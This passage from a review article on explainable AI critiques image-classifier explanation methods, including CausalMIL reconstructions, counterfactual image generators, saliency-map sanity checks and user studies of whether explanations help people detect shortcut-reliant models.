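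We can still work out what the unflipped reading would imply. Suppose a model assigns a share *a* of the images to the correct group of digits, and its errors have nothing to do with the flips. Its accuracy against the flipped labels is then

0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.25 + 0.5a

This changes CausalMIL's score on the digits from 0.892 to 0.696, compared with iCaRL's 0.688, and its score on the clothing images from 0.816 to 0.658, compared with iCaRL's 0.736. CausalMIL's large lead on the digits would almost disappear, and it would be behind on the clothing. Zhang and colleagues left out two rows of Lu and colleagues' table, the 75 per cent limit and the greyscale results, which would have made the problem easy to notice.

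This reading fits one of Zhang and colleagues' explanations for the lead, which is that MIL tolerates wrong instance labels well because a positive bag contains negative instances anyway. That tolerance would help a model recover the original groups of digits, but it could not help the model predict which labels a random number generator had flipped.

The claim that CausalMIL mostly ignores colour still holds. Against the unflipped labels, a model that used only colour would be right 67.5 per cent of the time in training and 30 per cent at test time, far below the reported 0.919 and 0.892. Matching iCaRL on the digits without any instance labels would still be a good result, but the table doesn't show that.

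### Finding the cause that remains

Reversing a cue tests only whether a model relies on that cue. Suppose the digits from 5 to 9 had thicker strokes than the rest, in both the training and test images. A model that used only stroke thickness would keep its accuracy when the colours switched, and we would wrongly conclude that it recognised digits. The same problem occurs naturally in the clothing images. Six of the nine categories are garments, and the other three are sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. A model might separate the garments from the footwear quite well using only how much of the top of the picture is empty, and reversing the colours would not reveal this.

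Accuracy is also an average over a test set, while an explanation is about one image. The direct test for a single image is to recolour it and see whether the model's answer changes. This is easy with artificial data, and it avoids the arithmetic about flipped labels because it compares two of the model's outputs and doesn't use a label.

ColoredMNIST is a poor test of heat maps, even when we know that a model uses colour. The colour is on the strokes of the digit, so colour and shape occupy the same pixels. A heat map that traces a green 8 would be equally appropriate for a model that uses the digit's shape and for one that uses only its colour. Separate maps for the red and green channels might distinguish the two models, and so might a score for the concept "green".

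In the marker test, a model that has learned "positive if there is no marker" labels a training bag positive because the marker is absent, so no instance in the bag is the right one to highlight. Attention will still give some instance the largest weight, and if that instance happens to be positive, the explanation will look perfect.

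## Reconstructions and generated images as evidence

A heat map can't separate a digit's colour from its shape because both occupy the same pixels, but a generated image can show the same digit with a different colour, slant or stroke thickness. Many methods that explain models with generated images use a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a pair of neural networks that learn to compress images and rebuild them.

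One network, the encoder, turns an image x into a short list of latent factors z, with a mean and a spread for each factor. The other network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from z. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstructions. The KL term penalises the encoder's distribution q(z|x) for differing from a fixed distribution p(z), usually a set of independent standard normal variables. This limits how much information the factors can carry about each image. The whole expression cannot exceed log p(x), the log-probability the model gives to the image.

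Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues note in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) that VAEs tend to produce blurry images. To see why, suppose each image is a row of five pixels, black except for one white stroke, which is at pixel 2 in half of the images and at pixel 4 in the rest, and the latent factors do not record which. If the decoder always draws the stroke at pixel 2, its squared error is 0 half of the time and 2 otherwise, or 1 on average. If it draws both pixels in mid-grey, its error is always 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Squared error therefore favours two faint strokes, although no image in the data looks like that.

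### Why images alone do not reveal the factors

Suppose a set of digits varies only in stroke thickness t and slant s, which are independent standard normal variables. We can define two mixtures of them:

u = (t + s)/√2  v = (t − s)/√2

The mixtures are also independent standard normal variables, and we can calculate t and s from them exactly. A VAE whose factors are u and v can therefore produce the same images, with the same probabilities, as one whose factors are t and s. The factors are not *identifiable*, meaning that the images give no basis for preferring either version. But changing u alters thickness and slant together, so an explanation based on u and v would not isolate either property.

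Extra information can distinguish between the two pairs of factors. Suppose we also know which of two pens produced each digit, and that thickness has a variance of 1 with one pen and 4 with the other. With the second pen, u and v have a correlation of 0.6. If we require the factors to be independent for each pen, we can rule out u and v and keep t and s. Zhang and colleagues build on an earlier result of this kind, in which the distribution of the factors depends on an additional observed variable. In CausalMIL, that variable is the bag that an image belongs to.

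Even then, the order and scale of the factors remain open. Slant might be factor 3 or factor 17, on any scale, and no factor comes with a name. This is roughly what Zhang and colleagues mean when they state that their factors are identifiable "up to permutation and componentwise transformations". Their published proof establishes less. It shows that if two versions of the model generate the same data, their factors satisfy

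T(z) = A·T′(z′) + c

where T and T′ are statistics calculated from the factors and A is an invertible matrix. Turning t and s into u and v is also multiplication by an invertible matrix, so this result does not rule out such mixing. Nor can the requirement from the pen example fill the gap, because CausalMIL allows the factors to depend on one another within a bag.

The digit bags may also be a poor source of extra information. Zhang and colleagues compare a bag to a group of objects under the same light, where we can work out the lighting by looking at the whole group. But a program fills each digit bag with separately chosen images, and nothing in the published description indicates that they share a pen, writer or slant.

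### CausalMIL's picture of a 4

CausalMIL is meant to separate causal latent factors from non-causal ones. For the digit 1, Zhang and colleagues give the stroke that makes it a 1 as an example of a causal factor, and the stroke's angle, thickness and colour as non-causal ones. The theorem doesn't separate the two groups. That is the job of the training objective, whose main terms are

log p(x\*|z\*) + m·log p(Y|z\*) − KL(q(z\*|x\*, B) ‖ p(z\*|B))

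Here B is the bag, Y is its label and m is a weight. The asterisk marks the one image in the bag that a linear classifier selects by its score. The terms reward an accurate reconstruction of that image, a correct label for the bag, and factors that fit the distribution expected for the bag. In the published settings, the max-pooled classification term has a weight of 1,000.

Zhang and colleagues present reconstructions as evidence that the method works. When 4 is the target digit, the reconstruction of a 4 has a clear U shape at the top and a blurred line at the bottom, while reconstructions of other digits are noise. They explain that the U is clear because it is crucial to being a 4, and that the line is blurry because people write it at different angles and the angle is irrelevant.

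A simpler explanation for the noise is that the decoder gets limited training on digits other than 4. If a positive bag contains one 4 and nineteen other digits, and the model selects the 4, the other nineteen images contribute nothing to the reconstruction term. The decoder still gets some training on other digits, because each negative bag also contributes one image.

Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of their method with parts removed, and the results suggest that selecting one image per bag is not enough to produce the noise. Without the KL term, the reconstructions looked much like those of an ordinary autoencoder, and they were not recognisable without the selection either. The clean result therefore needs both parts of the objective. The rule that labels the digits was the same in every version, so the changes in the pictures came from the training objective and not from the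 cause of the label.

The choice of target has a similar effect. The reconstruction of a 7 is noise when the target is 4 and a legible 7 when the target is 7. This confirms that the model can distinguish the target digit from the others, which its instance scores had already established, but it doesn't show which part of the digit the model uses.

The noise also gives reason to doubt that the theorem applies to the trained model. Applying it requires assuming that the model reproduces the distribution of all the images, and a model that turns most digits into noise does not. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fitting one image per bag differs from fitting whole bags, but argue that their results show the difference does no harm.

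The blurred line could come from averaging, as in the five-pixel example. Blur indicates that a part varies in a way the factors don't fully record. It isn't necessarily related to the label. A 4 without its stem is not a 4, so the stem matters even though its angle does not. An irrelevant mark in the same place on every 4 would be sharp in the reconstruction.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that reconstructing only one image per bag encourages the encoder to keep just the causal factors. This seems wrong, because slant and thickness change many pixels, so discarding them makes the reconstruction worse. Another of their results suggests that the encoder keeps some irrelevant detail. Some Japanese characters in their data have two handwritten forms with the same label, and the reconstructions preserve which form the writer used.

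A more basic problem is that the clear U might come entirely from directions in z that don't affect the linear classifier. The classifier computes w·z + b, so only movement along w can change its output. In the published settings z has 24 dimensions, which leaves 23 directions that have no effect on the output, but the decoder uses all 24 to draw the picture.

Zhang and colleagues never change a factor and report what happens. Three fairly simple measurements would test their reading.

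| Claim | Measurement | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The factors leave out style | Train a second model to predict the slant and thickness of 4s from z | Predictions no better than the average for all 4s |
| Each factor controls one property | Swap one factor between two 4s, decode them, and measure both images | Only one property changes |
| The U determines the answer | Move z along w and decode it, and also close the top of real 4s | The U changes in the decoded images, and the model's score falls for the closed 4s |

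The slant and thickness test has to use only 4s, because typical slant and thickness differ between digits. If it used all the digits, factors that recorded only which digit was present would still help predict style. Passing this test would not be enough by itself, since factors can leave out style without isolating what the classifier uses.

### Changing a factor and watching the classifier

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, do intervene on latent factors. They explain a classifier that has already been trained, and train a VAE with two groups of factors. The factors α should change the classifier's answer Y, while the factors β should account for the remaining variation in the images. Training maximises

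I(α; Y) + λ·D

where D measures how well the generated images match the real ones and λ is a weight. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing α reduces uncertainty about the answer. For two equally common answers, it ranges from 0, when α makes no difference, to log 2 ≈ 0.69, when α determines the answer.

Mutual information usually measures only association, but here the program draws α and β independently and generates an image from them, so α can be associated with the classifier's output Y only by changing the image. Because Y is the classifier's output, the method explains what the classifier does, not what determines the label in the data.

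In one experiment, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used one α factor and seven β factors to explain a classifier that distinguished 3s from 8s with 99.6 per cent accuracy. Changing α turned 3s into 8s and changed the classifier's answer, while changing the β factors altered features such as thickness and slant but not the answer.

In another experiment, with the digits 1, 4 and 9, increasing one α factor made the left branch of a 4 close into the loop of a 9 while the stem stayed fixed. This result somewhat supports Zhang and colleagues' view that the U is important, although it comes from a different classifier. It is also better evidence than a clear U in a reconstruction, because the classifier's answer changed with the image.

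They tested the factors quantitatively on pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats. For each image, they replaced one factor with a random value, decoded the result and ran the classifier on it. Randomising an α factor reduced accuracy substantially, while randomising a β factor had almost no effect. The training objective rewards this difference, so it is expected, but it confirms that the α factors control something the classifier uses.

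The method can also recover the right answer in a simple case with a known solution. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier and uncorrelated normal features, the best α factor moves the input along the classifier's weights, while the β factors move it at right angles to them. The proof does not cover correlated features, the case in which shortcuts arise.

Correlation between features can hide which one a classifier uses. Suppose the two digits match in every two-digit image, and a classifier reads only the right one. The VAE has to generate images like those in the data, so its α factor would switch both digits together. The classifier's answer would change, but we couldn't tell from the picture that the left digit had no effect. If the digits match in only nine out of ten images, the VAE can learn to change them separately, but its objective doesn't require each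 factor to control a single property.

### Judging a reconstruction by its looks

Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, also rebuilt digits from selected factors, but checked the rebuilt digits by eye. They trained an ordinary autoencoder to compress digit images into ten latent variables and recorded the class that a separate classifier gave each image. They then used six statistical methods for estimating causal effects from observational data to look for the latent variables that affected the predicted class.

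For the digit 3, the methods selected two variables, Z₂ and Z₇. When Khademi and Honavar set either one to zero, the rebuilt image no longer looked like a 3. When they set the other eight to zero instead, the image was distorted but recognisable. They conclude that the two variables caused the classification.

But the reported check does not run the classifier on the rebuilt images, so a variable that strongly affects a digit's appearance would pass even if the classifier did not use it. Setting a variable to zero is also arbitrary, since nothing makes zero a typical value in an ordinary autoencoder. Running the classifier on each altered image would have been easy and much more informative.

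They also tested the statistical methods on artificial data with twelve features, of which only the first three determine the label. All six methods found those three. Four also gave the twelfth feature a p-value of 0.04, which counts as an effect at the paper's threshold of 0.05, although the paper reports no effect for any irrelevant feature. With nine irrelevant features, such a false positive is not unusual.

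More importantly, this test can't show whether the network uses all three features. They are all close to 1 in one class and all close to −1 in the other, so they almost always have the same sign. A network that used only the first feature would give nearly the same answers, so observational methods would have almost no examples that reveal the difference. To find out, we would have to change one feature and leave the other two alone.

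### Digits whose thickness and slant we can measure

We can avoid judging images by eye if we measure the properties they are supposed to show. Castro, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Morpho-MNIST*, provide tools for this. To measure thickness, they enlarge a digit to four times its size, convert it to pure black and white, and find the centre line of each stroke. The thickness is twice the average distance from the centre line to the edge. They calculate slant from how the ink is spread around the digit's centre:

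slant = arctan(−S₁₂/S₂₂)

S₂₂ measures the vertical spread of the ink, and S₁₂ measures how its horizontal and vertical positions vary together. The ratio S₁₂/S₂₂ therefore measures how far the digit shifts sideways per unit of height.

Castro and colleagues can also set stroke thickness, by growing or shrinking it by a chosen proportion. They used these tools to study InfoGAN, a type of *generative adversarial network* (GAN). A GAN trains a generator to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and InfoGAN also makes some latent factors recoverable from the image. They calculated each factor's correlation with each measured property, controlling for the other factors.

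When the training data included thinned and thickened digits, one factor mainly controlled thickness and another mainly controlled slant. The thickness factor was also associated with height, because thicker digits tend to be taller. The same pattern appeared in measurements of digits generated from 1,000 randomly drawn sets of factors. In a different experiment, swellings and breaks were added to the strokes. The model had two extra on/off factors that could have recorded these changes, but it didn't learn to separate them.

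Another of their results applies directly to CausalMIL's pictures. They trained an autoencoder only on digits with strokes thinner than 3 pixels, and when they gave it thicker digits, it consistently rebuilt them thinner than the originals. Someone who saw only the rebuilt digits might conclude that thickness was irrelevant to a label, when they were thinner because the autoencoder had not been trained on thick strokes.

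*GLANCE* (Kori, Glocker and Toni, 2022) raises a related objection to many explanation methods. If a generator learns from the dataset alone, its images may be more faithful to the dataset than to the classifier. Their method, evaluated on Morpho-MNIST, instead generates images from the classifier's internal features. This is an improvement, but the paper goes too far in claiming that the images contain only features that are important to the classifier. A classifier's internal features can include information that its last layer does not use, as with CausalMIL's 24 dimensions.

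### Scoring counterfactual images

A *counterfactual image* shows how an image would look if something about it were different. In causal modelling, it might show how a digit would look with thicker strokes. In explainable AI, it usually shows what small change to the image would change the classifier's answer. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) study the causal kind in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* and note that the two kinds have different aims.

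Their models infer the details of the image that its known properties don't explain, set one property to a new value, and generate the image again with the same details. If a causal graph links that property to others, those change too. In their Morpho-MNIST data, for example, thickness affects brightness, so making a digit thicker also changes its brightness.

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) introduced three scores for such images. If F(x, p, p′) is the image produced from x by changing its properties from p to p′, they are

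composition = distance between x and F(x, p, p)

reversibility = distance between x and F(F(x, p, p′), p′, p)

effectiveness = error between p′ and the properties predicted from F(x, p, p′)

Composition tests whether an image stays the same when nothing should change, and reversibility tests whether undoing a change restores the original. Effectiveness tests whether the requested change took place. Melistas and colleagues left out reversibility because some changes can't be undone, and added scores for realism and for how little else changes. The table gives some of their results on Morpho-MNIST. The hierarchical VAE has several layers of latent factors.

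| | VAE | Hierarchical VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition, once | 2.60 | 0.44 | 3.81 |
| Composition, ten times | 7.70 | 1.55 | 11.70 |
| Thickness error after setting thickness | 0.109 | 0.086 | 0.228 |
| Thickness error after setting brightness | 0.333 | 0.224 | 0.680 |
| Requested digit recognised after changing the digit | 77.5% | 97.2% | 45.1% |

The hierarchical VAE was clearly the best of the three. The GAN failed to produce a recognisable version of the requested digit more than half the time, so a classifier that kept its answer on those images might be right.

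A good score on composition or reversibility means little unless effectiveness is also good. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns the original image gets a perfect score on both composition and reversibility. Trained models can come close to this. In one test in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, the setting with the best composition and reversibility had low effectiveness because the model ignored the requested change. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) explains that a model can reproduce images well without using the property it is supposed to change.

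The fourth row of the table is harder to interpret. Brightness does not affect thickness in the causal graph, but setting the brightness roughly tripled the error in thickness. The models may have changed the thickness by accident, or the thickness may have been measured wrongly. A separate network estimated it from the image, after training on data in which thickness and brightness go together. If that network used brightness as a shortcut, it would misjudge a thin digit with unusual brightness even if the image was correct. Measuring the strokes directly with Castro and colleagues' method could distinguish the two explanations.

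These scores also need some adapting for newer generators. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits composition because it isn't well defined for the guided diffusion models in that study. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), however, defines all three scores for diffusion models.

The three scores measure how reliably a generator changes one property. They don't involve the classifier we want to explain, so to learn what it uses, we still have to run it on the original and the changed image and compare its outputs.

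### Realistic images that change several things at once

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To produce a counterfactual, a typical method adds noise to a photograph until some details disappear, then removes it while steering the image towards one that the classifier would label differently. Oueslati and colleagues list three requirements for the result: it must change the classifier's answer, stay close to the original image, and look realistic. The last requirement matters because tiny, meaningless changes to the pixels can satisfy the other two.

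C-VCE builds a classifier into a diffusion model as a layer of named concepts that users can switch on or off. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, it reportedly changed the classifier's answer at least as often as earlier methods while staying closer to the original photographs. The named concepts make the edits easier to describe, but the images explain the built-in classifier and are not direct evidence about any other.

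A realistic image can still be an unfaithful explanation. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that a counterfactual may reflect the generator's biases as well as the classifier, and that a very realistic image may obscure the evidence the classifier used. For example, if most bearded people in the training photographs have dark hair, a generator that darkens someone's hair may also add a beard.

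*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes a blond-hair classifier whose answer changes to "not blond" when the method darkens the hair or adds a beard. These edits are informative because they are separate. If a single picture contained both, we could not tell which one changed the answer, because two different classifiers could give the same results for the original and the combined edit.

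| Image | Probability of "blond", classifier A | Probability of "blond", classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Darker hair only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Beard only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Classifier A uses hair colour, and classifier B has learned a shortcut. Only the two middle rows distinguish them. Some benchmarks count how many attributes changed. From that count, we could see that the combined edit changed more than one attribute, but not which change mattered.

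Sometimes a generator is designed to change several properties together. In an example from Melistas and colleagues, changing a face from male to female also removes the beard, because their causal graph has an arrow from gender to beard. That is reasonable for showing how the person would have looked if they were female. But the output of a classifier that used only beards would also change, and that change would be wrongly attributed to gender.

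*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) makes these choices explicit by separating the causal model of the concepts, the generator and the classifier. It also distinguishes the classifier's prediction from the true attribute. Its main measure is the *probability of sufficiency*, the probability that introducing a concept would produce a given answer in cases where both were absent. If adding a beard changed the answer to "not blond" in 80 out of 100 photographs of beardless people whom the classifier had called blond, the probability would be 0.8. This measures the classifier's behaviour directly if the generator adds only the beard, or if we know what else the causal model changes with it.

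In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent unwanted changes by using a VAE to separate causal factors from spurious ones, then penalising changes to the spurious ones. In one of their examples, changing a traffic sign's shape to turn "stop" into "go" is much less informative than changing its text.

This is bad advice for finding out what a classifier uses, though it would be good advice for finding out what makes a sign a stop sign. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may rely on spurious factors, but their method discourages the changes that would reveal this. If a model used only the right-hand digit of the two-digit images, the method would try to keep that digit fixed and look for some other change. If it found one that altered the left-hand digit and also happened to fool the model,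 the picture would suggest that the model used the correct digit.

A recent test of faithfulness has a similar weakness. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) proposes three conditions for a faithful counterfactual: it is realistic, similar realistic images get the same new answer, and the change follows the direction in which the classifier is most sensitive. The first and third conditions can conflict. If the two digits always match, a realistic change has to switch both, but a classifier that reads only the right digit is sensitive only to that digit. If we treat each digit as one dimension, the cosine between the realistic change and the most sensitive direction is 0.71, while the third condition requires a value close to 1.

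These conditions are impossible to check directly on real images, so the paper instead measures how often a counterfactual that changes the classifier's answer also changes a second classifier's answer. This helps detect meaningless pixel changes, which often fool only one model. But if the first classifier uses only the right-hand digit and the second uses only the left-hand one, a counterfactual that switches only the right-hand digit would explain the first classifier perfectly and still score zero.

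Making each change separately, as in the table of hair and beards, avoids this problem because the only classifier it needs is the one under study. But it also needs a generator that can change one property without changing the others, which is still difficult. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) tested several generators that alter the volume of one brain region at a time. For four of the regions, the error in the properties that should have stayed the same was larger than the error in the intended change.

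## How people judge explanations that look right

CausalMIL's clear U is persuasive largely because anyone can recognise it, and heat maps can persuade people in the same way. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether good-looking maps depend on the trained model at all.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the original. Random weights contain nothing learned from data, so a map that stays the same can't be describing what the network learned. The other test shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, though its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing.

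The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Those from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM, hardly changed as the weights became random. Guided Backprop's maps did change when the model was trained on shuffled labels, but they still gave positive attribution to most of the digit.

In the Integrated Gradients maps of a bird, the outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels also stayed similar when they ignored the signs of the attributions, but its correlation with the original ranking fell to about zero when they kept the signs.

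Two maps can look alike even when their expected rank correlation is zero. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 20 in a white digit and the rest black. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a value of zero. If we make two maps by independently giving the digit's pixels random positive and negative values, the expected rank correlation between the maps is zero. If we drop the signs, the correlation is about 0.98, because both maps rank all 20 digit pixels above the background. A viewer who sees only the strength of each pixel therefore sees the same digit in both maps.

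Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no model or training data. Some maps looked strikingly similar to it, especially those from Guided Backprop. A network with a single layer of random 3 by 3 filters helps explain why. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby neurons are active. The pattern of active neurons is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even though the network has learned nothing.

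Later work still uses these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends them to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses weight randomisation to support a new method. But passing them is only weak evidence for a method. A method that used the network's weights to generate meaningless noise would pass, because its maps would change completely when the weights were randomised.

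### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that failing a sanity check may be weak evidence too. If an image contains one white digit on a black background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit. A map that highlights the digit could then be correct for both networks, and the two maps would be similar because of the image.

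They describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers explain. So they designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from the correct map for a random one.

| Images | What the network has to do |
|---|---|
| Digits, half of them with the bottom half deleted | Decide whether the digit is complete |
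| Digits with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added | Name the digit (one network) or the addition (another network) |
| Pairs of small ImageNet photographs in random positions, one from each of two groups of five classes | Name the photograph from the first group |

On complete digits, Guided Backprop produced clearly different maps for the network trained to detect deletions and for a random network. In the second task, both networks reached 99 per cent accuracy. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient each highlighted the digit for one network and the added shape for the other.

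In the third task, the network reached about 77 per cent accuracy. For a picture of an espresso beside a baboon, labelled "espresso", both methods highlighted only the espresso. They highlighted both photographs for a random network and for one trained on ImageNet but not on the pairs.

This refutes the claim that Guided Backprop is always independent of the model, although the evidence consists of example maps. Someone with an ordinary picture of one object still can't tell from its Guided Backprop map whether the network has learned anything. The redesigned tasks also compare networks that differ in every layer, so a method could pass even if its maps depended only on the lower layers and not on the upper ones, which turn features into an answer. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) again found that Guided Backprop's maps barely changed when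 they randomised the upper layers of a photo classifier.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests may be too weak to choose between methods, and suggest comparing methods on specific tasks with known answers instead.

### A watermark that attracts attribution

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, varied what the network learned while keeping the test images the same. They trained networks on three versions of a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each. The third had no watermarks.

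The networks trained on the first version did use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images similar to their training images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the second version scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test image.

If attribution maps reflected this difference, the watermark should have stood out much more for the first group of networks. Clark and colleagues divided the average attribution per pixel in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. For all five methods and all three kinds of network, this ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent.

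The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. In a comparison of the first two groups, whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained only 2 or 3 per cent. An edge filter that used no network also put more weight on the watermark.

They then inverted the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. This changes the pixel values while leaving the image looking the same. Two of the methods, a version of SHAP and a version of LRP, now gave the watermarked area *less* attribution when the watermark was present, so they respond strongly to the raw pixel values. Two others still marked the watermark and seem to respond more to its edges.

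Clark and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that attribution depends mostly on what stands out in the image, largely independently of the model. The networks that never saw a watermark in training scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 when most dogs had one, so the watermark probably did affect their outputs. A map that marked it would then be partly faithful, even though the watermark had nothing to do with what the networks had learned. Comparing each network's outputs for the same photograph with and without the watermark would show how much of the attribution is justified. But the small difference between the first two groups makes the maps a poor way to find shortcuts, because they are about equally likely to mark the watermark whether or not the model has learned to treat it as evidence.

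### Whether people can spot a faulty model

In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw photographs, the model's answers and attribution maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The table gives the median ratings for three of the five models.

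| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People rejected the model trained on wrong labels most firmly, overwhelmingly because its answers looked wrong. They also rejected a model with a randomised output layer and a model tested on unfamiliar breeds because of their answers. The maps mattered more in people's judgement of the model that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that these maps did not highlight what they expected, but they were less sure what to conclude, and some still recommended the model.

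That study had no group without maps, and any odd map might have made participants suspicious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added such a group in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and told only some participants that the model in the study might rely on a shortcut.

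To check that the faulty models used the shortcut, the researchers first added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the class associated with the shortcut. They classed a model as faulty if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if less than 10 per cent.

| Participants saw | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
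|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The concept scores came from TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's answer depends on a concept that the user names. Only people who received both these scores and a warning rejected the faulty model. This makes sense, because users have to think of a shortcut before they can test for it by name. The maps helped somewhat, since unwarned participants rated the faulty model 3 with maps and 4 without. But a rating of 3 means that someone is undecided, which might not stop them from using the model.

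Explanations can also give false alarms by marking a feature the model doesn't use. Adebayo and colleagues added a visible tag to dog photographs and measured how closely each explanation map resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 for a model that used the tag and 0.77 for one that didn't. The plain gradient scored 0.71 and 0.76, so its map resembled the ideal slightly more when the model didn't use the tag. These results are consistent with the watermark experiment.

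*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. However, it proposes a score for the explanation methods, and a person can still overlook information that such a score detects.

### Confidence in wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each, using photographs of birds and everyday objects. In one task, people saw a model's answer with an explanation and judged whether the answer was correct. The class names were hidden, so people had to rely on the explanation. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72 per cent of the correct answers and 67 per cent of the wrong ones. The other three methods, BagNet and two prototype networks, also led people to believe more than half of the wrong answers about birds.

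Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations encourage trust. Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. But the study had no group without explanations, so it couldn't measure how much the explanations raised belief. People who knew nothing about birds might have accepted most answers anyway.

Another task reduced the effect of people's general tendency to agree by showing four possible answers, each with its own map. For birds that the model had classified wrongly, participants using Grad-CAM found the correct answer 26 per cent of the time, which is about chance, but they identified the model's answer 54 per cent of the time. The maps therefore contained some information about the model but almost none about the correct answer. Testing only whether an explanation helps people find the right answer would not reveal this difference.

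Kim and colleagues also found that three localisation scores for Grad-CAM, including the pointing game and IoU, had a correlation close to zero with people's confidence in the model's answer. People also judged their own understanding poorly. Their average rating of it fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 when they learned how they had done. They still wanted a model without explanations to be 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations, and the margin was larger for high-risk uses.

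### How accurate an explanation has to be

Switching from Grad-CAM to another method changes how the heat map looks as well as how accurate it is. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew their own explanations to vary accuracy alone. Each of their 200 participants saw curves of 200 points that mostly wandered at random. One stretch of 30 points in each curve contained an added peak for class A or valley for class B. A heat map highlighted a stretch of the same length, which overlapped the true one by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the participant's group.

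Participants predicted how "the AI" would classify each of 40 curves, with feedback on only the first 20. The answers came from the rule that generated the data, not from an actual AI, so the explanation's accuracy could be known exactly and was the same for the data and the supposed model.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Correct predictions | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
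| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would get 50 per cent of the answers right. At an overlap of 70 per cent, most people learned almost nothing, and nobody got more than 75 per cent right. The comparison between overlaps of 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive. An attribution map with 70 per cent of its mass in the right place would do well on many of the benchmarks described earlier. The two scales aren't equivalent, because real maps have errors other than a sideways shift, but the result is a good reason not to assume a fairly high benchmark score is good enough for users.

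Perfect explanations did not ensure that people learned the rule either. Of the 51 people in the 100 per cent group, 23 got at least 80 per cent right, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could state the rule; nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. People's confidence was again an unreliable sign of understanding. In the 70 per cent group, 40 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent of those with perfect explanations.

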